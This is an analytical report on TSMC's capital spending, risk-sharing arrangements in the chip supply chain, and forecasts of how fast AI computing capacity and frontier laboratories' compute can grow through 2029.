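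TSMC therefore tries to check demand for itself. It talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers, and tracks the progress of their buildings and racks to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. On the October earnings call, Wei said that TSMC had also sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at American data centres. He had told analysts in July that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but could not rule out a dip before then.

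TSMC has given no capex figure for 2027, saying only that spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than in the previous three years. It could keep that promise without raising annual spending above the 2026 budget, since three years at that level would total $186 billion, 84% more than the $101 billion of 2023–25.

Analysts expect a faster increase. SMM gives an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, JPMorgan also expects $90 billion in 2027, and $109 billion in 2028. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times the usual yearly increase.

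TSMC's board approved $29.4 billion of capital spending in August, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026), and another $40.9 billion in November, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電核准1.34兆元資本預算 建廠與擴充產能*. Together, the approvals exceed the 2026 budget. But the November approval covers long-term capacity plans and research equipment for 2027, so the total is not a forecast of spending in any single year.

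### Thompson's argument about competition

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, calls TSMC the brake on the AI buildout and blames today's shortage on its flat capital spending from 2022 to 2024. The hyperscalers increased their capital spending soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC's fell in each of the next two years. Fabs take years to build, so the effect on supply appeared later.

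Thompson accepts that TSMC is behaving rationally. Most of a foundry's costs are fixed, so they continue when orders fall, and spare capacity weakens its prices for years. He objects that TSMC avoids this risk by passing another to the hyperscalers, which lose revenue if TSMC builds too little to supply the chips they need. Forgone sales don't bankrupt a company, so this loss is easy to overlook, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

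In his view, asking TSMC to build more will not help, because it has already declined to take the risk. Only a credible rival would change its decision, by making it worry about losing customers permanently. The rival would also build fabs of its own.

The newsvendor rule supports his reasoning. If half of the customers TSMC turns away wait and buy later, the average margin it loses falls from 2 to 1, and it should aim to meet all demand only 25% of the time. If all the customers it turns away instead took both this order and the next one to Intel, TSMC would lose 4, and its best target would rise to 57%.

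Thompson's claim that a rival's fabs would add to TSMC's is less certain, because both companies would need EUV machines, which are already scarce. An analyst asked Wei in July whether competitors might take more of ASML's production slots. If they did, some of the rival's new capacity would replace capacity that TSMC could have built. But in the longer run, the extra orders would give ASML a reason to expand.

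TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in 2023 because phone and computer sales were weak. Even in 2025, AI accelerators provided less than a fifth of its revenue. With sales falling and accelerators still a small part of its business, TSMC had good reason to hesitate before building fabs for them.

### Past gluts and the case for caution

The chip industry has often built too much. After the dot-com boom, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, and foundries had half-empty fabs. Memory makers expanded during the pandemic, then lost heavily when demand for phones and computers fell. In 2023 SK hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Micron reported a net loss of $5.8 billion for its fiscal year. They stopped building new fabs, which contributed to the current shortage.

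Intel's experience is closer to what Wei fears. It spent heavily on fabs for a foundry business before it had large outside customers, and the division reported an operating loss of more than $13 billion in 2024.

The cost of a mistake is also rising. TSMC says each thousand wafers of monthly capacity costs substantially more on N2 than on N3, and will cost even more on A14, the node planned for 2028. In the newsvendor example, raising the cost of capacity from 3 to 4 while the selling price stays at 5 lowers the best target from 40% to 20%.

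TSMC could nevertheless afford to overbuild by more than it used to. At the third quarter's rate, it makes about $110 billion of operating profit a year. If it writes off the 2026 budget over five years, the cost is $12.4 billion a year, so leaving everything it bought in 2026 idle would use up about 11% of that profit. In the third quarter, it reported a gross margin of 66.4%, against a long-term target of at least 56%, and a return on equity of 45.5%, against a target in the high twenties.

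Several years of heavy spending would be harder to absorb. JPMorgan forecasts that TSMC will spend $261 billion from 2026 to 2028. Spread over five years, that is $52 billion a year, nearly half of TSMC's current operating profit. In a slump, TSMC would also lose orders at its older fabs. Wei's caution therefore makes more sense for the 2028 plans than for the 2026 budget.

### Why the signal weakens up the chain

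Toolmakers have even more reason to be cautious than foundries, because their sales depend on how fast chip production grows. Suppose chipmakers own 300 EUV machines. To add 10% more capacity in a year, they buy 30 more. If they want 20% instead, orders double to 60. If growth stops, orders fall to zero, even though the fabs are making as many chips as before. A toolmaker that had expanded to supply 60 machines a year would then have idle factories.

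Suppliers also plan for less growth than their customers forecast, and even modest caution compounds along the supply chain. Suppose an AI laboratory plans to double its computing capacity, and each supplier acts on only four-fifths of the growth its customer predicts. The cloud company prepares for growth of 80%, the chip designer for 64%, the foundry for 51%, ASML for 41%, and Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, for 33%.

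In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why the laboratories would not pay for more mirrors if a dollar of fab capex can bring in more than a hundred dollars of AI revenue. Dylan Patel compared the supply chain to a whip, in which a movement at the handle takes a long time to reach the tip. He thought offering Zeiss $10 billion to expand would change its plans, but that someone would have to do the same for every other company in the chain.

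He expects no such offer before 2029, "because the world is capital constrained". The laboratories should earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, but he expects the industry's capex to reach about $2 trillion, of which only about $200 billion will go to fab equipment.

A general shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation, since $10 billion is half a percent of $2 trillion, and TSMC alone held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. But the companies with the most to gain have other profitable ways to spend their money. A laboratory that can earn 50% a year by renting more computing would want $10 billion spent on new mirrors to return about $51 billion if the benefit took four years to arrive.

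The company that paid would also have no guarantee of getting the chips. Zeiss would sell the extra mirrors to ASML, which would sell machines to several chipmakers, which would sell wafers to the laboratory's competitors as well. To secure its share, a buyer would need an agreement with each company in this supply chain. ASML is better placed to pay because it buys the mirrors itself, and it has already helped fund Zeiss's expansion.

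Dylan Patel pointed out that memory and substrate makers had raised prices quickly and TSMC slowly. Memory makers want to expand because prices are high, but they are still waiting for new cleanrooms, so construction time now explains more of the delay in memory than a lack of incentive does.

### Ways to share the risk

Customers can encourage a supplier to build by increasing what it earns from a sale or by reducing what it loses if capacity stands idle. A take-or-pay contract, for example, reduces the loss because the customer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. The next table applies the newsvendor rule to several such arrangements, using the same illustrative foundry.

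| Arrangement | Margin on a sale | Loss if idle | Best chance of meeting demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Loan, or prepayment that the foundry must refund | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Price raised from 5 to 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Customers cover half the loss | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Subsidy for a third of the capacity cost | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Customers cover 80% of the loss | 2 | 0.6 | 77% |

For the foundry to build as much capacity as suits the whole chain, customers would have to cover 80% of its loss on idle capacity. The foundry would then bear 20% of the loss, matching its 20% share of the chain's margin.

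A prepayment changes the foundry's decision only if the foundry can keep the money when the customer cancels. Otherwise it is a loan, and TSMC already has enough cash to fund its expansion. Loans are more useful to smaller suppliers, such as substrate makers, that might struggle to pay for a new factory.

Nvidia has taken on a lot of risk by committing to purchases in advance. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion at the end of its first fiscal quarter, in April 2026, to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. The latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company might also prepay suppliers or give them other financial help to speed up their expansion.

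These commitments could be expensive if Nvidia's sales stop growing. Its forecasts for the current quarter imply a cost of sales of about $37 billion, or $148 billion a year at that rate. It has committed to $203 billion in supplies for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, about $55 billion more than it would need if sales stayed level. Nvidia's earlier charge for unsold H20 chips came partly from similar purchase obligations. The risk to suppliers depends on what Nvidia would owe them if it cancelled, which may vary between contracts.

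Much of the money falls due too soon to support a new fab.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (remainder, to January 2027) | $69 billion | 18% |
| 2028 | $203 billion | 52% |
| 2029 | $92 billion | 24% |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion | 7% |

A fab started in late 2026 would probably begin volume production in 2029, which falls almost entirely in Nvidia's fiscal 2030. Only 7% of the commitments extend that far. The rest mainly reserve output from fabs that already exist or are under construction. They can still lead suppliers to equip those fabs sooner, and they give suppliers some confidence that such a committed customer will want more later. But they do not protect suppliers against a collapse in demand in 2029 or 2030.

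An equity stake gives the customer a share of the supplier's profits and losses. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested about €3.9 billion in ASML shares and promised another €1.4 billion for research, partly to speed up the development of EUV. The chipmakers were sharing the cost of a machine they all needed, and nobody has yet offered Zeiss a similar arrangement on a comparable scale. Even with this money, chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019.

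More recently, the US government converted subsidies into a stake of almost 10% in Intel, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company. These deals helped Intel's finances, but Intel still needed orders for its fabs, and the investment did not commit Nvidia to having its accelerators made there.

Subsidies lower the foundry's cost whether or not the fab is busy. The United States offers a tax credit of up to 35% for fabs and chipmaking tools. In the newsvendor example, a credit of that size would raise the foundry's target from 40% to 61% if the fab cost no more than it would elsewhere. But American fabs cost more, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. Some of the subsidy therefore covers the higher cost of an American fab rather than extra capacity.

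Patel says that China's chip industry receives more in subsidies than those of all other countries combined. Chinese chipmakers can therefore expand with less concern about a glut, although export controls limit the tools they can buy.

### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Customers could put the most direct pressure on TSMC by moving orders to a rival, but doing so is a large risk. They must redesign their chips for a different process, and may face delays and worse performance. If TSMC responds by building more capacity, customers that stayed also benefit. Thompson argues that the hyperscalers should move orders anyway, because they will lose more if the shortage continues.

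Some customers are preparing to move. Apple had reportedly reached a preliminary agreement with Intel, which Nvidia has also been considering, according to Tom's Hardware's *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*. JPMorgan found that some customers were evaluating Intel and Samsung, but it expects TSMC to stay about one process generation ahead of both. Switching is also slow because of the roughly five years of preparation Wei described.

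Neither Intel nor Samsung is likely to relieve the shortage before 2028. An early, firm order with either company could affect TSMC's plans sooner, because TSMC would see the threat years before its rival delivered any chips. An evaluation that never leads to an order gives TSMC much less reason to respond.

A customer can also build its own fab. The newsvendor rule implies that a company that makes chips and profits from using them should build more capacity than a foundry would, because it keeps the whole margin. This is the economic argument for Musk's planned Terafab in Texas. But an inexperienced company with poor yields would pay for capacity and get few working chips. Terafab would also compete for the same tools, and Tom's Hardware reports that Musk's team has offered suppliers extra money for priority.

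Musk and TSMC may share the Terafab project. Musk said on social media that TSMC might sublease part of the site, "but nothing more than that", according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC's Wei then told investors in October that the two sides were discussing cooperation and that TSMC was also considering Texas for its own expansion. But he insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab.

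A sublease could reduce TSMC's risk. Musk would pay for the building and bear the loss if it stood empty, while TSMC would contribute the tools and experience. If the building and cleanroom made up a third of the cost and TSMC paid rent only for the space it used, the effect would be similar to covering a third of TSMC's loss on idle capacity. TSMC's best target would rise from 40% to 50%. The two sides have not published any terms, so this example only illustrates why TSMC might be interested.

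TSMC's firmness in the discussions about who runs the fab also shows how strong its position is, since a company worried about losing its customers would probably be less firm. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought the main message of the October call was TSMC's growing willingness to use its bargaining power.

### Whether building plans have changed

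TSMC changed its plans during 2026. It raised its capex budget by $8 billion at the midpoint and brought the second Arizona fab forward. Its decision to build four more N3 fabs is stronger evidence of a change in policy, because Wei said in October that TSMC had not usually added capacity to a node once it reached its target. That practice protected the company from owning too many fabs for a process that customers were about to leave.

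It is harder to tell whether risk-sharing caused TSMC to raise its budget. The investment research firm Morningstar attributes the increase to the hyperscalers' larger spending plans for 2027. TSMC cites customer demand and its own checks on data centres. Nvidia's commitments more than doubled in the quarter when TSMC raised its budget, so they may have helped convince Wei. But Nvidia's total also includes memory, packaging and substrates, and Nvidia has not said how much goes to TSMC.

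Competition may also have played a part. Wei said in July that TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans capacity, and in October that it did not want to "leave food on the table for others", as 聯合新聞網 quotes him. Both remarks fit Thompson's argument, although a chief executive would say similar things to reassure customers tired of waiting.

The link between high prices and new capacity is clearer in packaging and memory. Nvidia has paid packaging companies to add capacity. SK hynix's long-term contracts give it a reason to fill new cleanrooms as soon as they are ready, but customers signed many of those contracts after the memory makers had decided to build.

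For TSMC, the evidence points more to stronger confidence in demand than to a transfer of risk. If its revenue grows by 30% in 2027, even capex of $90 billion would be only 39% of sales, well below the share it spent in 2021 and 2022. Actual spending has also risen more slowly than the plans. Market Business News puts capex for the first nine months of 2026 at $40.6 billion, so to reach its budget TSMC would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. The company says chipmaking tools are in short supply, which may prevent it from spending as fast as it now wants to.

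## How fast AI computing capacity can grow, and what that means for frontier AI

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Fabs cannot expand nearly that fast. OpenAI's capacity could grow faster because AI companies bought a growing share of the world's advanced wafers and OpenAI rented a growing share of the resulting chips, but neither share can exceed 100%.

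### Four factors behind a laboratory's growth

The computing power that a laboratory adds in a year is

advanced wafers × AI's share of those wafers × computing power per wafer × the laboratory's share of the chips

The growth rates of the four factors multiply. The table splits up a fourfold yearly increase, which was OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025.

| Factor | Growth per year | Basis | When it stops |
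|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafer output | 1.3× | JPMorgan forecast and arithmetic | When new fabs stop opening |
| AI's share of those wafers | 1.4× | Remainder | At 100%, if not before |
| Computing power per wafer | 1.4× | Rough estimate | When chips stop improving |
| **New computing power worldwide** | **2.5×** | Epoch AI estimate | |
| The laboratory's share of the chips | 1.6× | Remainder | At 100%, if not before |
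| **The laboratory's computing power** | **4×** | Epoch AI estimate | |

Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that quarterly additions to worldwide AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales began. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity by each chip's peak 8-bit performance relative to an H100. Most of its estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, and they count delivered chips, some of which are not yet running.

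Capacity to make advanced wafers would grow by about 30% a year in 2027 and 2028 if JPMorgan's forecasts are right. The world made about 280,000 wafers a month of the N3 and N5 generations in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. TSMC's new N3 and N2 lines should raise capacity to about 410,000 a month by the end of 2026, and the additions that JPMorgan forecasts would bring it to about 700,000 by the end of 2028.

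Computing power per wafer rises in jumps. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 does about 2.4 times as much computation as an H100. But it has two large dies instead of one, so a wafer of B200 dies has only about 1.2 times the computing power of a wafer of H100 dies. Rubin does more than twice as much computation per watt as Blackwell and draws 64% more power, so each chip does at least 3.3 times as much. If Rubin's two dies are similar in size to the B200's, computing power per wafer rose about fourfold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, or 1.4-fold a year.

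The increases in the two shares are one-time gains. Once both stop rising, a laboratory's computing power grows only as fast as wafer output and chip design allow, which is 1.8-fold a year (1.3 × 1.4) instead of fourfold.

A rising share can add a lot while it lasts. If AI's share of advanced wafers went from 12% to 60% in three years, it would contribute

(60 ÷ 12)^(1/3) = 1.7

a year. After that, taking every remaining wafer would raise supply by another 67%, once. The two percentages in this example are real estimates but not of the same thing. Four large designers used about 12% of all N3 and N5 wafers in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis' figure of just under 60% for 2026 covers N3 alone. Across all advanced nodes, AI's share is probably still well below 60%. It should also have room to rise on N2, where 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that TSMC expects yearly capacity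 to more than double in 2027.

In January 2026, TSMC told analysts that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. If wafer prices stayed constant, 57% revenue growth would mean 57% more AI wafers each year. If each wafer also provided 1.4 times the computing power of the previous year's, total computing power would grow 2.2-fold a year. That is a little below Epoch AI's trend, and growth would be lower still if wafer prices rose. But Wei suggested in October that the company's estimate may be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

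### Patel's forecast in gigawatts

Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, roughly 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. He calls 80 gigawatts the upper bound for 2028. OpenAI's records give a rough way to convert these figures into computing power. Its power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so computing power per watt rose by about a third a year.

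| Year | Gigawatts added | Growth in gigawatts added | Growth in computing power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | – | – |
| 2027 | 50 | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| 2028 | 70 | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| 2029 | 95 (midpoint) | 1.4× | 1.8× |

On these figures, the growth of new capacity slows every year and falls to 1.8-fold, the same rate as in the wafer calculation. The match is some evidence for that rate, but not strong evidence, because both estimates assume that TSMC's plans determine how fast capacity grows.

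Useful capacity may grow faster than the table implies. Patel says that the accelerators now going into data centres do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Peak computing power also doesn't reflect improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a lot for AI agents that work through long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak computing power.

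### How a laboratory outgrows the world supply

The five largest frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) still had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the total for all accelerators then in operation at about 16 million, so the five had around 38%, including 18% for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The rest ran social-media recommendations, image generators, open models and ordinary cloud customers' work.

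A laboratory can therefore expand by paying more than these users, even if no extra wafers are made. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI (2026), combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Much of the money went into computing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

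Patel estimates that the two laboratories are taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. He thinks they would need 70–80% in 2028 to reach 100 gigawatts between them. The next table compares two paths that start from about 4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In one, the laboratories' share of additions follows his estimates and levels off at 75%, and in the other it stays at 30%.

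| End of year | Rising share: gigawatts | Growth | Constant share: gigawatts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13 | 3.3× | 13 | 3.3× |
| 2027 | 36 | 2.7× | 28 | 2.2× |
| 2028 | 88 | 2.5× | 49 | 1.8× |
| 2029 | 159 | 1.8× | 78 | 1.6× |

The rising share postpones the slowdown by about two years. In 2029, when the share stops rising, the laboratories' growth drops to 1.8-fold. The table may slightly overstate their capacity, since Patel's own estimate is just over 5 gigawatts for each laboratory at the end of 2026.

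Even so, the two would together have 88 gigawatts in 2028, short of 100. Reaching 100 would take 92% of the 70 gigawatts added that year, or 81% of Patel's upper bound of 80. Their 88 gigawatts would be 44% of the roughly 200 he expects to exist worldwide. Because their machines would be newer than average, they would have just over half of the world's AI computing power if efficiency improves by a third each year.

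Price will probably limit the laboratories before they reach the arithmetical limit. Anyone who can run an open model profitably on a GB300 will pay $10–15 million per megawatt a year, so the laboratories have to offer more. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt a year to obtain 70% of new capacity in 2028. At those prices, the 52 gigawatts they add that year would cost $1.3–2.6 trillion a year, and their older capacity about $0.4 trillion more. To cover this from sales, they would have to increase their combined revenue 17- to 29-fold from its August level by the end of 2028, or 3.4- to 4.2-fold a year. Their revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so such growth is conceivable, but few companies have sustained it from a base of $105 billion.

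The owners may also refuse to sell. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta have their own frontier labs to supply, and long contracts commit much of the cloud capacity to other customers.

### The case for a slowdown, and what 2026 has changed

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors will probably pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding whether to fund the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each stage needs bigger facilities than the last, so investors wait longer to see what it earns.

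| What limits the laboratory | Investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. It put OpenAI's computing at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The accumulating delays would push that date to about 2035. It said the effect could be half as large if builders found ways to shorten the work.

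The growth rate in that forecast is already out of date. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Patel's figure of 5 gigawatts for the end of 2026 would cost around $240 billion to install at the GB300 prices used earlier. That is close to the level at which Epoch AI expected a laboratory to need new fabs.

Investors also waited less than the argument assumed, funding new data centres before the previous ones had shown a return, and TSMC started about 19 fabs in parallel. Most importantly, the laboratories avoided most of the lead time by renting capacity that hyperscalers had begun building years before. As the laboratories' share of that capacity rises, less is left for them to rent. The argument was wrong about 2026 but may be right about 2029, when further growth will depend on fabs that companies have to order now.

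Epoch AI's newer argument, from May 2026, relies on this shrinking headroom. Suppose the two leading laboratories together have 20% of the world's computing capacity, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. For them to keep growing fourfold after that, the whole industry's capacity would have to grow fourfold too. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, spending would have to rise 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3), from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029, roughly a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

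Money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted in June that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so more of the growth will depend on lenders. Patel expects the borrowing to raise interest rates across the economy, including on mortgages, bank funding and government debt. He guesses that Meta, which recently borrowed at 5–6%, would willingly pay 8%. He considers higher rates one of the main reasons that the industry will build less than its profits would justify.

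In other forecasts, chip supply is less of a constraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production is unlikely to prevent the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, provided that investment continues. This is because, as noted above, a single company can take a large part of the stock. The report cites an estimate that one company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. It also says that a model could be trained by 2030 with 100,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. That is 5.2-fold growth a year for seven years, which seems optimistic for the last two years if the headroom runs out in 2028.

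*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by counting chips. It used an earlier estimate that accelerator production could grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year, reaching 7.4 million to 144 million chips in 2030. If recent trends continued, the largest single system would need about 2 million chips, or 1–27% of that year's output, so supply would not rule it out. Patel's 95 gigawatts in 2029 would power about 46 million accelerators if each drew as much as a GB300, or fewer if they were Rubin chips. The GB300 figure is already well within the paper's range for 2030.

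*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, estimates the most computing that fabs could make possible over a decade. It concludes that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone would give the world more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing by 2034. That limit is far above any current trend. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the world's stock would have to grow about fivefold every year until the end of 2034 to reach the limit. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would produce less than 1% of that total. The result is evidence against scenarios in which AI needs an enormous amount of computing and gets it within ten years, but it provides little evidence about whether growth will slow in 2029.

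Most of these forecasts predict that capacity will keep growing, but they differ on when growth in a leading laboratory's capacity will slow from around fourfold a year to about twofold. The evidence favours 2028 or 2029, because fab plans for those years are largely settled and the laboratories' share can't rise much after that. Wafer output could exceed the plans, as ASML's output of EUV machines has, but a share of 80% can grow by only a quarter before it reaches 100%.

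### What slower growth would do to AI research

Patel estimates that laboratories use 50% of their computing to test ideas, 10% to train the models they release and 40% to serve customers. Slower growth in computing capacity would affect these uses at different times.

The largest training runs could keep growing quickly for a while after growth in total capacity slows. Anthropic used 200 megawatts or less for its main Mythos run, at most 4% of the 5 gigawatts it should have at the end of 2026. If runs continued to grow fourfold a year while total capacity grew 1.8-fold, the largest run would use half of the total after about three years. Epoch AI made the same point in 2025 and expected runs to grow faster than total capacity for one or two years.

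The machines for a run also have to work closely together, and Patel says that splitting a run between sites is difficult. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

Experiments would run short of computing sooner, because they use half of it and larger training runs would take some of that share. Researchers could test fewer ideas, or test them only on small models, where a method that fails at full size may still look good. A laboratory can protect its research by serving fewer customers, but that gets more expensive as revenue per gigawatt rises. In an example from Dwarkesh Patel, a laboratory with 20 gigawatts moves a tenth of its computing from customers to training. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, it would give up $200 billion a year.

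Dylan Patel expects laboratories to do this anyway. He thinks they are already putting most of their additional computing into research, because Anthropic keeps adding capacity while its revenue is rising more slowly than it did early in 2026. Revenue growth may have slowed for other reasons, such as Anthropic withholding models, so his inference is plausible but unproven. If he is right, customers would be the first affected by slower growth in computing supply, through higher prices and tighter usage limits. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens already seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

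Better algorithms can make up for part of the loss. Dwarkesh Patel says the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in physical computing gives a rough measure called effective compute.

| Case | Physical computing | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4× | 3× | 12× a year | 11 months |
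| Only physical computing slows | 1.8× | 3× | 5.4× a year | 16 months |
| Algorithms slow as well | 1.8× | 2× | 3.6× a year | 22 months |
| Algorithms fully compensate | 1.8× | 6.7× | 12× a year | 11 months |

Progress therefore slows by about a third if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and by about half if that rate falls to twofold. To cancel out the slowdown, algorithms would have to improve almost sevenfold a year.

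Whether algorithmic progress would also slow depends on how much it relies on large experiments. Epoch AI thinks it relies on them heavily, and expects a shortage of computing to make new methods harder to find. The best evidence against this view comes from China, where Patel says most leading laboratories have only 100–200 megawatts in total. In June, Epoch AI found that the most capable open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This shows that a laboratory can follow the leaders closely with a small fraction of their computing. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could lead with so little, because followers know which approaches have worked and can learn from the leaders' published models.

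Scarce computing also gives researchers more reason to look for efficient methods. Nishball and colleagues report a 14-fold gain from software on unchanged chips, which suggests that there was still plenty of inefficiency in serving models. But such savings are easiest to find early on. Slower compute growth would most likely slow progress rather than halt it. Epoch AI points out that even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years and each new chip would be better than the last.

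### What pauses do to the demand for chips

Developments in August 2026 suggest how deliberate slowing affects chip demand. OpenAI had not yet released its Astra model and had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic was withholding a successor to Mythos. Patel worries that withholding models could stall revenue per megawatt. That could also limit bidding for new capacity, because a laboratory that earns less from each megawatt can no longer outbid everyone else.

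A short pause in training has very little direct effect. If training uses 10% of a laboratory's computing, stopping it for two weeks idles 0.4% of the laboratory's supply for the year. Stopping experiments as well would raise that to 2.3%. The laboratory still pays rent on the idle accelerators, but it can use them to serve customers who are waiting for capacity.

Withholding models for a year or more would matter more. If OpenAI and Anthropic took 30% of the capacity added in 2027 instead of 45%, they would free 7.5 gigawatts for other buyers, who currently pay $10–15 million per megawatt a year. The owner in the GB300 example breaks even at $2.75 an hour, or about $11.6 million per megawatt a year, so most of the released capacity could still cover its costs. The premium that SpaceX has been able to charge would disappear first, and chip orders would fall only if the extra supply pushed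 rents below the break-even level.

It would be much more serious if the two laboratories stopped expanding completely. They would leave 22.5 of the 50 gigawatts to other buyers, who would have to increase their planned purchases by more than 80% to absorb it. Lenders who had relied on the laboratories' growth would probably stop financing new data centres well before the chips piled up.

TSMC's October results suggest that the pauses of August and September did not change its view of demand. It raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth and kept its spending plans, according to Focus Taiwan. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports that Wei saw no sign of AI demand slowing. He did say he was cautious about 2027 because expensive components were hurting sales of consumer devices.

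Wei also cites open models as a reason for confidence, saying in 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026) that their wider use makes AI cheaper to adopt and so increases demand for advanced chips. If a laboratory withholds its best model and customers run an open one instead, they still need accelerators, though they may pay less for them.

These results are weak evidence about a longer slowdown. TSMC had started most of the wafers it would sell in the fourth quarter before the September pauses, and it had committed most of its 2026 budget even earlier. A change in demand would show up first in its plans for 2028 and in the prices of new rental contracts.

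A slowdown by American labs alone would also have little effect on China's separate supply chain. Patel expects Chinese fabs to supply 5–10 gigawatts of accelerators in 2028, and thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, including some foreign chips. If most of those chips were domestic, he says, the 50 gigawatts would provide about as much computing power as 20 gigawatts of American chips.

### Why capacity would keep growing after a pause

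Wafer output in 2027 and 2028 will depend largely on decisions chipmakers have already made. Even if every customer stopped asking for more capacity at the end of 2026, TSMC's output could still rise into 2029, because the N3 fabs due to open in 2027 and 2028 would still be ramping up.

In a slump, TSMC would cut wafer prices before it left a finished fab idle. It has already paid for the building and tools, so it gains from running them as long as a wafer sells for more than the materials, power and labour that go into it. At a gross margin of 66.4%, the average price could fall by almost two-thirds and still cover the direct cost of production. That cost includes depreciation, which TSMC bears whether or not it makes the wafer, so the price could fall further before running the fab stopped being worthwhile.

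Projects at an earlier stage are easier to stop. TSMC can finish a building and delay the tools, which make up most of the cost. It has also postponed fabs when its plans changed, as in Arizona and Kumamoto. A long pause would therefore affect supply only slightly in 2027, more in 2028 and greatly from 2029.

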